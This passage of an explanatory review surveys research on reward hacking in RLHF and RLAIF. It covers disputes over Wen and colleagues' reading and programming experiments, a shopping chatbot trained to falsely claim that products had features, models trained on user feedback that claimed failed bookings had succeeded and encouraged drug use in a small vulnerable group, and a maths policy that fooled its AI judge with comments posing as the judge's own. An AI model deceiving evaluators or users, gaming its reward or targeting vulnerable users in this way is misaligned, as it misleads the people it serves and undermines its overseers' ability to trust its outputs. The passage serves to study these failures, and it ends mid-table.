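The rerun changed several things at once, so its result could have come from the newer model or the new prompts instead of the full stories. To check, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see what difference it made. They kept the newer model and the reasoning step, but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model.

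| Run | Model and answer format | Story available in training | Accuracy | Reward hacking, as Chandna and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Llama 2, answer first | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | Slight fall, near chance | Yes |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | Little better than chance | No |
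| Full rerun | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Whole story for both | 49% → 72% | No |

The last two rows show that access to the story made a large difference to accuracy. But reward hacking was already absent in the ablation. This is hard to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' claim that the hacking was "entirely due to issues 1 and 2", meaning the missing story in the reward model and the shortened one in the policy. Both problems were present in the ablation, so they can't have caused the hacking on their own. The older model or the original answer format must have contributed, unless the difference between the runs was due to chance.

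Chandna and colleagues didn't test those two possibilities separately. They argue that it hardly matters which was responsible, because a result that disappears with a newer model or a slightly different prompt is fragile either way. That is a reasonable criticism of the original experiment, but it differs from the claim that the missing text explains everything.

The results in the table also depend heavily on the definition of reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues use here to mean a rising reward combined with falling accuracy. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points and was close to chance throughout. A small rise instead would be enough to change "yes" to "no" in the table.

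On the usual, broader definition, reward hacking doesn't require accuracy to fall. Chandna and colleagues indicate that reward rose during training in the runs they compare, and in the ablation the model still learned little beyond guessing. That looks much like the original problem. If so, the missing text may well have caused most of that problem, but the ablation can't support the claim that reward hacking had disappeared. Without a human evaluation, there is no way to tell whether people would have found the ablation model's arguments more convincing than before.

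### Whether the paper disclosed the limits

Chandna and colleagues also say that the shortened stories and the limited information were "not actually mentioned anywhere in the paper", which suggests to them that these were bugs rather than design choices.

This is partly wrong. In an appendix table of training data, Wen and colleagues list what each model received. For the task-specific reward model, they list the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, but not the passage, so a careful reader could have worked out that this reward model did not receive it.

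But only a very careful reader would have noticed this. The same table lists only the question and answer options as the policy's input, although the policy also received the opening of the passage. A reader could easily have assumed that the table was shorthand and that the passage was always included. Wen and colleagues don't explain the omission or discuss how it would affect the reward. They also don't mention that the code shortened the passages, so the criticism is correct on this point.

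### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In their reply on LessWrong, Wen and colleagues defend both the realism of the training and their description of its effect as unintended.

They say truncation, which shortened the stories, is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the TRLX library they used. They accept that leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but say many other companies can't. The computing costs Chandna and colleagues report for their rerun support this.

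Still, common practice is a weak defence, because cutting the occasional overlong prompt is different from cutting nearly every passage in a reading test to about a tenth of its length. A developer with limited computing power could have used shorter passages, or selected the part of each passage that contained the answer. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions that had mostly become unanswerable.

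Wen and colleagues say they deliberately left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They point to earlier debate experiments on QuALITY in which the judges also couldn't read the whole passage.

The comparison with those experiments is not very close. The judges in the debate study that supplied the training verdicts had no time limit. According to Chandna and colleagues, they also had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real, and in some versions they could hear from an opposing debater or question the adviser. The reward model had to predict their verdicts without this help.

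A reward model with no passage is also a poor imitation of the study's hurried readers, who could search the passage for a quotation. The error rates show how much this helped. If half the outputs are correct, the approval identity implies that h − f equals one minus twice the error rate. For the initial model in the general-reward comparison, readers made errors 40.8% of the time, so h − f was about 0.18. Each extra point of correctness would therefore have raised these readers' approval by about 0.18 points, compared with zero for an evaluator that can't tell right from wrong.

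The reply looks stronger for the later stages of training. Readers misjudged 48.2% of the trained model's outputs, which puts h − f at about 0.04, so by then even people who had the passage gave the model almost no incentive to be right. But the model reached that point by training against a reward model that did not have the passage. Hurried readers would have rewarded correctness somewhat at the start, so training on their verdicts might have gone differently.

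### Was the effect unintended?

Chandna and colleagues argue that the reading experiment should count as intended sophistry because its flaws pushed the model so strongly towards persuasion. Wen and colleagues reply that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that a model's exploitation of a reward isn't intended just because the reward made it possible. This must be right, since otherwise almost every known case of reward hacking would count as intended.

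Each side's account of the missing text is in tension with its own conclusion. If the truncation was a bug, as Chandna and colleagues believe, "unintended" is a fair description of its effects. If the flaws in the reward were part of the design, as Wen and colleagues now say, their experiment more closely resembles the studies they had contrasted with it.

The reply describes the work as a model organism, an AI system that researchers deliberately build with a flaw so that they can study it. In the paper, however, Wen and colleagues said they were studying behaviour that emerges from "standard, innocuous practices", which they contrasted with the "brittle rewards designed to be hacked" in earlier work by Denison and colleagues. A reward model that lacks the text needed to check an answer is also a brittle reward, even if nobody designed it to teach deception.

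Wen and colleagues say in their reply that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may disagree about where to draw the line. The argument is easier to settle if intention and realism are treated separately. There is no sign that anyone tried to train a model to mislead on the reading task, so the effect was unintended in the ordinary sense. But the training was unlike what a competent developer would choose. The paper's importance depended on the effect being both unintended and the product of normal practice, and for the reading task only the first is true.

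### What remains of the reading result

The problems that Chandna and colleagues found lie in how the models were trained, and they don't change what the human evaluators did. With the passage in front of them, the evaluators accepted the trained models' wrong answers much more often than the initial models'.

The reading experiment therefore still shows that a model trained against a reward model can learn to persuade people it has never encountered. It shows this for a case where the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check its answers. Similar conditions could arise in practice, for instance when a model has to answer questions beyond its ability and its evaluators can't verify the answers.

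The experiment can't support an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF would mislead people. Chandna and colleagues think its flaws significantly inflated the effect, and the approval identity gives good reason to agree. When a model can find the right answer and the evaluator can often recognise it, being right also earns reward. We shouldn't expect the experiment's rises of about 24 points in the false positive rate to hold in that situation.

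A fairer test would give the policy the full passage and train the reward model on the verdicts of people who had the passage but only a few minutes to use it. New evaluators would then judge outputs from before and after training. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, or any other repeat of the human evaluation with the truncation fixed.

### What remains of the programming result

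The programming experiment had length limits too. The code allowed 384 tokens for the problem description and another 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues say in one place that roughly 30% of descriptions were cut short, and in another that about 35% were. The policy might have been missing information it needed to solve those problems. Some of the reference solutions in APPS also exceeded the limit for programs.

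They suggest that these limits could have changed the style of the programs. A policy that loses reward when a program is cut off might learn to write dense code. A policy that is given only part of a problem might add code for cases the missing text could have described. Either change would make programs harder to read, as the trained model's wrong programs were.

This is a plausible explanation for the style, but Chandna and colleagues ran no training to test it. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect in programming.

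That doubt is reasonable. Most problem descriptions fitted within the limit, so the policy usually received the whole problem. The reward also depended on running the program on two simple tests, so unlike the reading reward, it contained information about correctness. A correct program would pass both tests unless it was cut off, and many wrong programs would fail.

In the control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing every test, and correctness improved while the false positive rate rose much less. The researchers mention no change to the length limits. If the limits were the same, they can't explain the difference in results between the two rewards, which is a further reason to think the weaker tests are the more likely cause.

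The re-examination therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading result, although the programming result was weaker to begin with because it relied on few evaluators and an automatic reward. It is reasonable evidence that training on an incomplete check produces wrong programs that pass similar checks by people, but weaker evidence about whether human ratings would have had the same effect.

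## Other models trained on human approval or user ratings

The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment leaves open whether training on approval has the same effect elsewhere. Other teams have trained models on ratings and found that they then produced more misleading text. But these teams mostly used a language model as the rater, and often used another to decide which outputs were misleading. Only one of them gave a trained model's answers to people who had to act on them.

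### A shopping assistant that learned to say yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed results. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. The study compared two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after training on customer satisfaction.

The trained models came from an earlier paper by much the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In its main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot has a table of each product's features, but the customer can't see it and has to ask.

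The training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger Meta model, rather than from people. It played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with the better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task. Both papers call the method RLHF, but it is strictly reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

To test the result, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and wrote three versions of its table entry. The first said the product had the required feature, the second said it didn't, and the third didn't specify. A language model then classified the chatbot's answers by what they claimed. The figures below are the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature.

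| Entry in the product table | Llama-3-8B, before → after | Llama-2-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

Because the three versions were equally common, one can calculate how far a customer could trust a "yes" from Llama-3-8B. The product table supported about 73% of the model's positive claims before training and about 39% after.

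The simulated customer couldn't tell a true "yes" from a false one, and the reward models in the disputed reading experiment had the same flaw. But the reading model usually couldn't find the right answer, whereas the shopping chatbot had it in its prompt and training rewarded it for saying something else. Missing information, which Chandna and colleagues blame for much of the reading result, therefore can't explain this one.

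Liang and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot had become confused about the products. They asked it directly whether a product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p. They compared this with its claim to the customer, y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 1 means that the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs exactly or, as with a consistent liar, reverse them exactly. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had not so much lost track of the truth as become less committed to reporting it.

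This comes closer to showing that a model misstates what it knows than anything Wen and colleagues measured. But it treats the probability of a one-word answer as the model's belief, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this probability may not fully capture the model's uncertainty.

### Four kinds of misleading text

Liang and colleagues then had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, check answers for four kinds of misleading language. The answers came from the shopping task, from 2,400 scenarios in which assistants with 100 different roles give advice or recommend products, and from a set of political questions. The table gives the increases they report after training.

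| Kind | Meaning | Shopping | Assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

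Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the trained model's shopping answers receiving the top rating of 5. Liang and colleagues describe this as a 48% increase.

One example shows how an answer can please a customer without containing a plain lie. The customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Before training, Llama-3-8B named the two products that had one and correctly said the cheaper one cost $302. After training, it recommended a $268 product as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and didn't mention that the table didn't specify its filter.

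The increases are much smaller outside the shopping task, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned to please this particular customer and some of that behavior carried over to other conversations.

The scores also depend on o3-mini's judgement of qualities that people barely agree on. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to look for one of the four kinds in answers from the assistant-role scenarios, with ten people judging each case. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI scorer matched the majority verdict in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed.

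In a second study, 300 people read the scorer's verdicts and reasoning, and agreed with 89–96% of the verdicts. This is weaker evidence, because a confident explanation can persuade people to accept a verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The scorer's instructions list "might" and "could" as typical weasel words, but an honest chatbot needs such words when the product table doesn't specify a feature. The increase in false claims about products is stronger evidence because it is based on comparing each claim with the table.

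### What happened when people did the shopping

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language harmed the customer. They scored utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest. Before training, answers with paltering were associated with a utility 0.49 lower than answers without it, holding the other three kinds fixed. After training, the difference was 0.89.

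*Machine Bullshit* describes this as a measure of how often "humans make poor decisions", but it describes no experiment in which people chose products. The measure comes from *RLHS*, where Llama-3.1-70B made the customer's decisions, so the analysis shows a simulated customer being misled.

In a separate study in *RLHS*, people did make the decisions. The paper mainly tests a remedy, which is to simulate what happens after the purchase and tell the rater before asking for a rating. A customer who learns that the television isn't 8K has no reason to reward the chatbot for claiming it was.

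The researchers recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping scenario. Half interacted with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half with a version trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome. Both versions were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and could keep or return it. All participants then rated the service again.

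| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally happy with both chatbots at first, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, which is direct evidence of people being misled.

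However, nobody in the study used the original model, so the results can't show how much training on immediate ratings changed people's decisions. The simulations suggest that this training made decisions worse. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, the simulated customer's satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Together, the human study and the simulations make a reasonable case that the training caused the harm, but only in the simulations did the researchers measure how a model changed during training.

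The participants also had no way to check the chatbot's claims. Expertise would hardly have helped, because the products were fictional and only the chatbot had the specifications. A reviewer who can look up the source is in a much better position.

### A null result on faked compliance

If training on preferences made models less honest in general, other kinds of dishonesty should increase too. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) looked for one such increase and didn't find it.

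Researchers studied how models respond to harmful requests, such as for instructions to make a dangerous chemical. A model can refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by writing instructions that look dangerous but don't work. In one example, the model QwQ-32B described how to synthesise two chemicals that don't exist.

The researchers explicitly gave more than 80 models this choice. Each model read a harmful request along with examples of all three strategies, reasoned about them, chose one and wrote its answer. Many models chose to fake compliance, but the rate varied widely, even between models from the same developer.

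To find out whether preference training was responsible, the researchers compared public copies of models saved at different stages of training, from two families, Tülu-3 and MiroThinker. In each family, one copy had learned only from example answers, and the other had also gone through DPO. The copies without DPO faked compliance slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

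This is some evidence against the idea that preference training makes models more dishonest in general. The evidence is limited because it covers two model families, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. It also has little bearing on the shopping result, because the two studies measure different things.

The shopping chatbot misled an ordinary customer about a product, and its training rewarded this. A model that fakes compliance with a harmful request misleads the person who made it, which may protect other people. Panfilov and colleagues don't suggest that the preference data for Tülu-3 or MiroThinker rewarded such answers. If the data contained few fake instructions, or raters didn't particularly prefer them, there would be no reason to expect an increase in faked compliance.

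The models in the two studies also had different tasks. Panfilov and colleagues gave each model a list of options that included dishonesty and counted how often the model chose it. Liang and colleagues let the chatbot answer freely and checked its claims against the facts. A model could become more misleading in ordinary conversation without becoming more likely to choose dishonesty from a list.

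Panfilov and colleagues found that fake instructions fooled every AI judge they tried, but they didn't test whether the fakes fooled people. Simple probes on a model's internal activations could reliably detect the deception, whereas Wen and colleagues' probe had failed on their RLHF-trained model. This fits the idea that Wen and colleagues' model may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, since a model that deliberately writes flawed instructions presumably represents them as flawed.

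### Ratings by users and by paid annotators

Developers have traditionally hired annotators to rate outputs, but they can also collect ratings from users, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. User ratings are free for the developer and arrive continuously. They also reflect what customers like, which gives companies a commercial reason to train on them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that user ratings are easier to exploit than annotators' ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversation they rate, so a model can learn to treat different users differently. The difference is smaller when annotators chat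 with the model themselves, because they also reveal something about who they are.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which requires only ratings of individual answers, not comparisons between them.

Their booking task is the most relevant to whether models learn to mislead evaluators about correctness. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, for example, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is much like the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' theoretical example, except that here a language model learned the behaviour in training.

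The other tasks covered therapy-style conversations, advice about risky choices, and politics. The model learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour when users rewarded it for this. Encouraging harm is a serious failure, but it is different from making a wrong answer look right.

Most people probably would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy task in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. The conversations described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the effect persisted without these descriptions.

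The average rate of misleading behaviour can be low even when a model misleads most users in a small group. If a model misleads 90% of vulnerable users and nobody else, and those users make up 2% of the population, it misleads only 1.8% of users overall. A small random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. In the experiments, standard tests of flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

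Filtering the training data helped only partly. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings. But it learned to talk users out of booking instead, and users who decided not to travel would not find out that the booking tool had failed.

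These experiments involved no real users, and language models scored most of the behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that Wen and colleagues' study with people makes their own results more credible, because annotators should be harder to exploit than users. The later criticism of the reading experiment weakens that support, but it doesn't affect the argument about what a model can learn from a conversation.

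In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI as attributing such problems to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. The developer's explanation of its own product is valuable evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but it isn't a controlled comparison and doesn't establish how many users came to believe something false.

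### When preference data amplify flattery

Flattery can mislead someone who already holds a mistaken belief, because they may take agreement as confirmation. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. This doesn't show that the raters came away believing anything false.

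Such a preference also doesn't determine what training will do. Shapira and colleagues work out when training will increase agreement with a user's false belief. They make the usual assumption about reward models, that the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds of a rater preferring one to the other. If raters 60% of the time prefer an answer that agrees with the false belief to one that corrects it, the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points higher.

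Under the e^(β·r) reweighting described earlier, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. If the original model agrees with the user 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4. With β = 1, agreement rises to 27%. With β = 5, the odds grow by a factor of 7.6 and agreement reaches 65%, so a mild preference among raters makes agreement the model's usual behaviour.

If the original model had agreed 1% of the time, the same strong optimisation would have raised agreement to only about 7%. Making a model more confident in the facts before preference training should therefore reduce the damage, even if raters keep the same bias.

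Shapira and colleagues average over answers because real answers vary in quality. When optimisation is weak, agreement increases if the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one is above zero. This condition is different from agreeing answers winning most comparisons.

For example, suppose a model has one agreeing answer and four equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of three dull corrections 70% of the time, but to an excellent fourth correction only 5% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons. But its average log-odds of winning are (3 × 0.85 − 2.94) / 4 = −0.10, so it scores lower than the average correction. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, training with β = 1 reduces this to about 5%, mostly by making the excellent correction more common.

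This suggests that developers can reduce flattery without finding unbiased raters, if they can produce corrections that raters clearly prefer. But under strong optimisation the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few exceptionally appealing answers that agree with the user can increase flattery even when corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its original level. In the first example, that penalty is 0.41 points, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. But the method requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs during training, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

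Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will produce more flattery than training on ratings from independent annotators, but they haven't tested this. Someone who rates answers to their own question may share the misconception in it, and so prefer the answer that repeats it. An independent annotator is less likely to share the misconception. Chatbot Arena, which supplied the votes for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, collects ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

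### Raters who missed a swapped choice

The raters in the studies so far had definite preferences, even if misguided ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people keep track of the preferences they have just expressed.

Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and pick the better one, as annotators do for RLHF. Four times per person, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, said it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

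One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this replacement as specific and accurate.

Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. It is probably too narrow, because it matches the standard calculation for 200 independent trials, but each participant contributed four. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without reporting it, since nine reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

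In the study, the experimenter misled people about their own choices, and no trained model was involved. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because annotation platforms don't normally swap people's answers, and a person can make a sensible choice without remembering it well. The finding is more worrying for developers who rely on written explanations to check ratings, because participants' explanations for the swapped answers were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write.

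Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which is another sign that the ratings were unstable. To find out how unreliable labels affect training, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. Reversing 10% reduced the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer watching accuracy could easily miss the problem.

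Noisy labels also made the reward model's scores depend more on answer length. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. A policy trained against such a reward model could get higher scores by writing longer answers, whether or not they were correct.

AI judges wouldn't necessarily give more stable ratings than people. In a similar test, Wu falsely told fifteen language models that they had chosen the other answer, and nine of them almost always detected the error. But when Wu openly pressed the models to abandon their choice, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials.

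## Models trained against a weaker AI judge

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge reads a question and the policy's answer and decides whether the answer is correct, and that verdict is the reward.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about their team's research at Google DeepMind, gives two practical reasons for developers to train this way. Nearly every task has some quality that a program can't check, such as whether code is easy to maintain. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens, too much for a person to read during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation.

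AI judges appeal to researchers mainly because their verdicts are cheap. A small experiment in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) needed 64 verdicts per training step, or 9,600 over 150 steps. At the $1.50 to $3 per verdict that Wen and colleagues paid their readers, one run would cost $14,400 to $28,800, and Wang did more than 40 runs.

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems because a program can check every final answer against a known one. Researchers can therefore track how often the judge accepts the model's answers and how often the answers are correct throughout training. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct.

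### A policy that overtook its judge

The largest of these experiments is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post. The policy, a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

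The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the reference answer. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the fraction of those verdicts that accepted the solution.

During training, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose to a peak of 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising. When the researchers rewarded correct final answers directly, accuracy reached 77.3%, so the policy was capable of learning more than it did from the judge's rewards.

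The main objections to Wen and colleagues' reading experiment do not apply to this result, because the policy could solve most of the problems and the judge had all the information it needed to check the answers. The judge's verdicts were also informative enough to raise accuracy early in training, but reward hacking still followed.

The policy used some crude methods, such as inserting comments that posed as the judge's own or an opponent's. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also skipped steps, used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

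These habits carried over easily to new problems. When the reward came from true labels, the policy scored much better on training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, while solving each problem correctly takes different mathematics. If so, a policy could learn to exploit a judge from relatively few problems and then do the same on new ones.

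In a preliminary test, they also had the judge choose the better of two solutions, which is how people often give feedback in RLHF. The policy hacked this reward faster, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. One might expect the opposite, since seeing a right solution could help the judge notice errors in a wrong one.

### Measuring the judge's agreement with the truth

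Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). This is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the judge's verdict and the gold label. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The formula is

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. In the notation of the approval identity, where p is the share of solutions that are right and A is the share that the judge accepts, this becomes

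MCC = (h − f) · √(p(1 − p) / (A(1 − A)))

The first factor, h − f, is how much more often the judge accepts right solutions than wrong ones, which is also the policy's incentive to be right. In the opening example, f rises from 0.40 to 0.65 with nothing else changed, and MCC falls from 0.30 to 0.05. MCC would also fall if someone persuaded the judge to reject right solutions, so it can be used to detect hacking in either direction.

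Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. This definition is slightly imperfect because the square root makes MCC depend on the policy's accuracy as well as on the judge. The effect is small at the accuracies in this experiment. A judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3 scores 0.62 when the policy is right 65% of the time and 0.60 when it is right 75% of the time. Under judge-only training, MCC fell steadily while reward rose and, after the peak, accuracy fell, so the decline would count as reward hacking even on the stricter definition that Chandna and colleagues used.

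### Adding a trained critic

Kenton and colleagues then turned the training into a debate. The same policy also played a critic, which read each solution and wrote a short argument against it. The judge read the solution and the argument before voting. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
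|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True labels | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on true labels, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held steady afterwards. Developers who lack true labels can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

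The evidence for a higher peak comes from three judge-only runs, four debate runs and one run with true labels. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but says this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

Slower training may explain some or all of the stability. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. The solver therefore probably changed less with each step, which could have delayed reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. A run with only the judge, at the same lower learning rate, would help to settle this.

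Training also overrode the models' prompts when the reward favoured different behaviour. One critic was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution. When a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training still raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, because right answers were easier to defend.

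### The critic hacked the judge too

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic began writing much longer arguments and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques above a set length, and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They now think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge's flaws unless something restrains them.

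Some of the short critiques identified steps that the solver had skipped, but even at this length others quibbled over the wording of the problem or relied on emphatic formatting. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is tolerable in principle, because developers would deploy only the solver and discard the critic's arguments. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But they also worry that a length limit strict enough to stop the hacking may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

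A further test suggests that persuading this judge of the truth is hard and takes a different skill from recognizing that a solution is wrong. The researchers trained critics with true labels against a fixed solver. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment from about the same time, in which Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this reward hacking got worse over training.

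The approval identity shows how a solver can improve while its judge deteriorates. Suppose a critic's objections lower h from 0.9 to 0.4 and f from 0.4 to 0.1. If the solver is right 80% of the time, the judge's verdicts go from 84% correct to 50% correct. But the solver's incentive to be right, h − f, falls only from 0.5 to 0.3, so training still rewards right solutions more than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues think the two results differ because the policy in the other experiment could already solve most of its easier problems, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict how much it could reason. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and training methods, and nobody has tested which difference mattered.

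It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none. They cite another 2026 experiment, by Gould and colleagues, in which critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. That experiment selected the best of many outputs instead of training the models.

### Whether the errors fool other judges

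A model trained against one judge might learn errors that exploit that judge's quirks and would not fool any other. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. The model judged its own answers and then trained on those judgments. Zhou made it answer without showing any reasoning, which kept its accuracy at around 20%.

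The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou gives a breakdown for one run, in which the false positive rate, f, rose from 0.65 to 0.91, while the share of right answers accepted, h, was 0.96 before and after training. This matches the last row of the table in the opening section, where training only makes wrong outputs more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's leniency barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

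Zhou then showed the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% → 91% |
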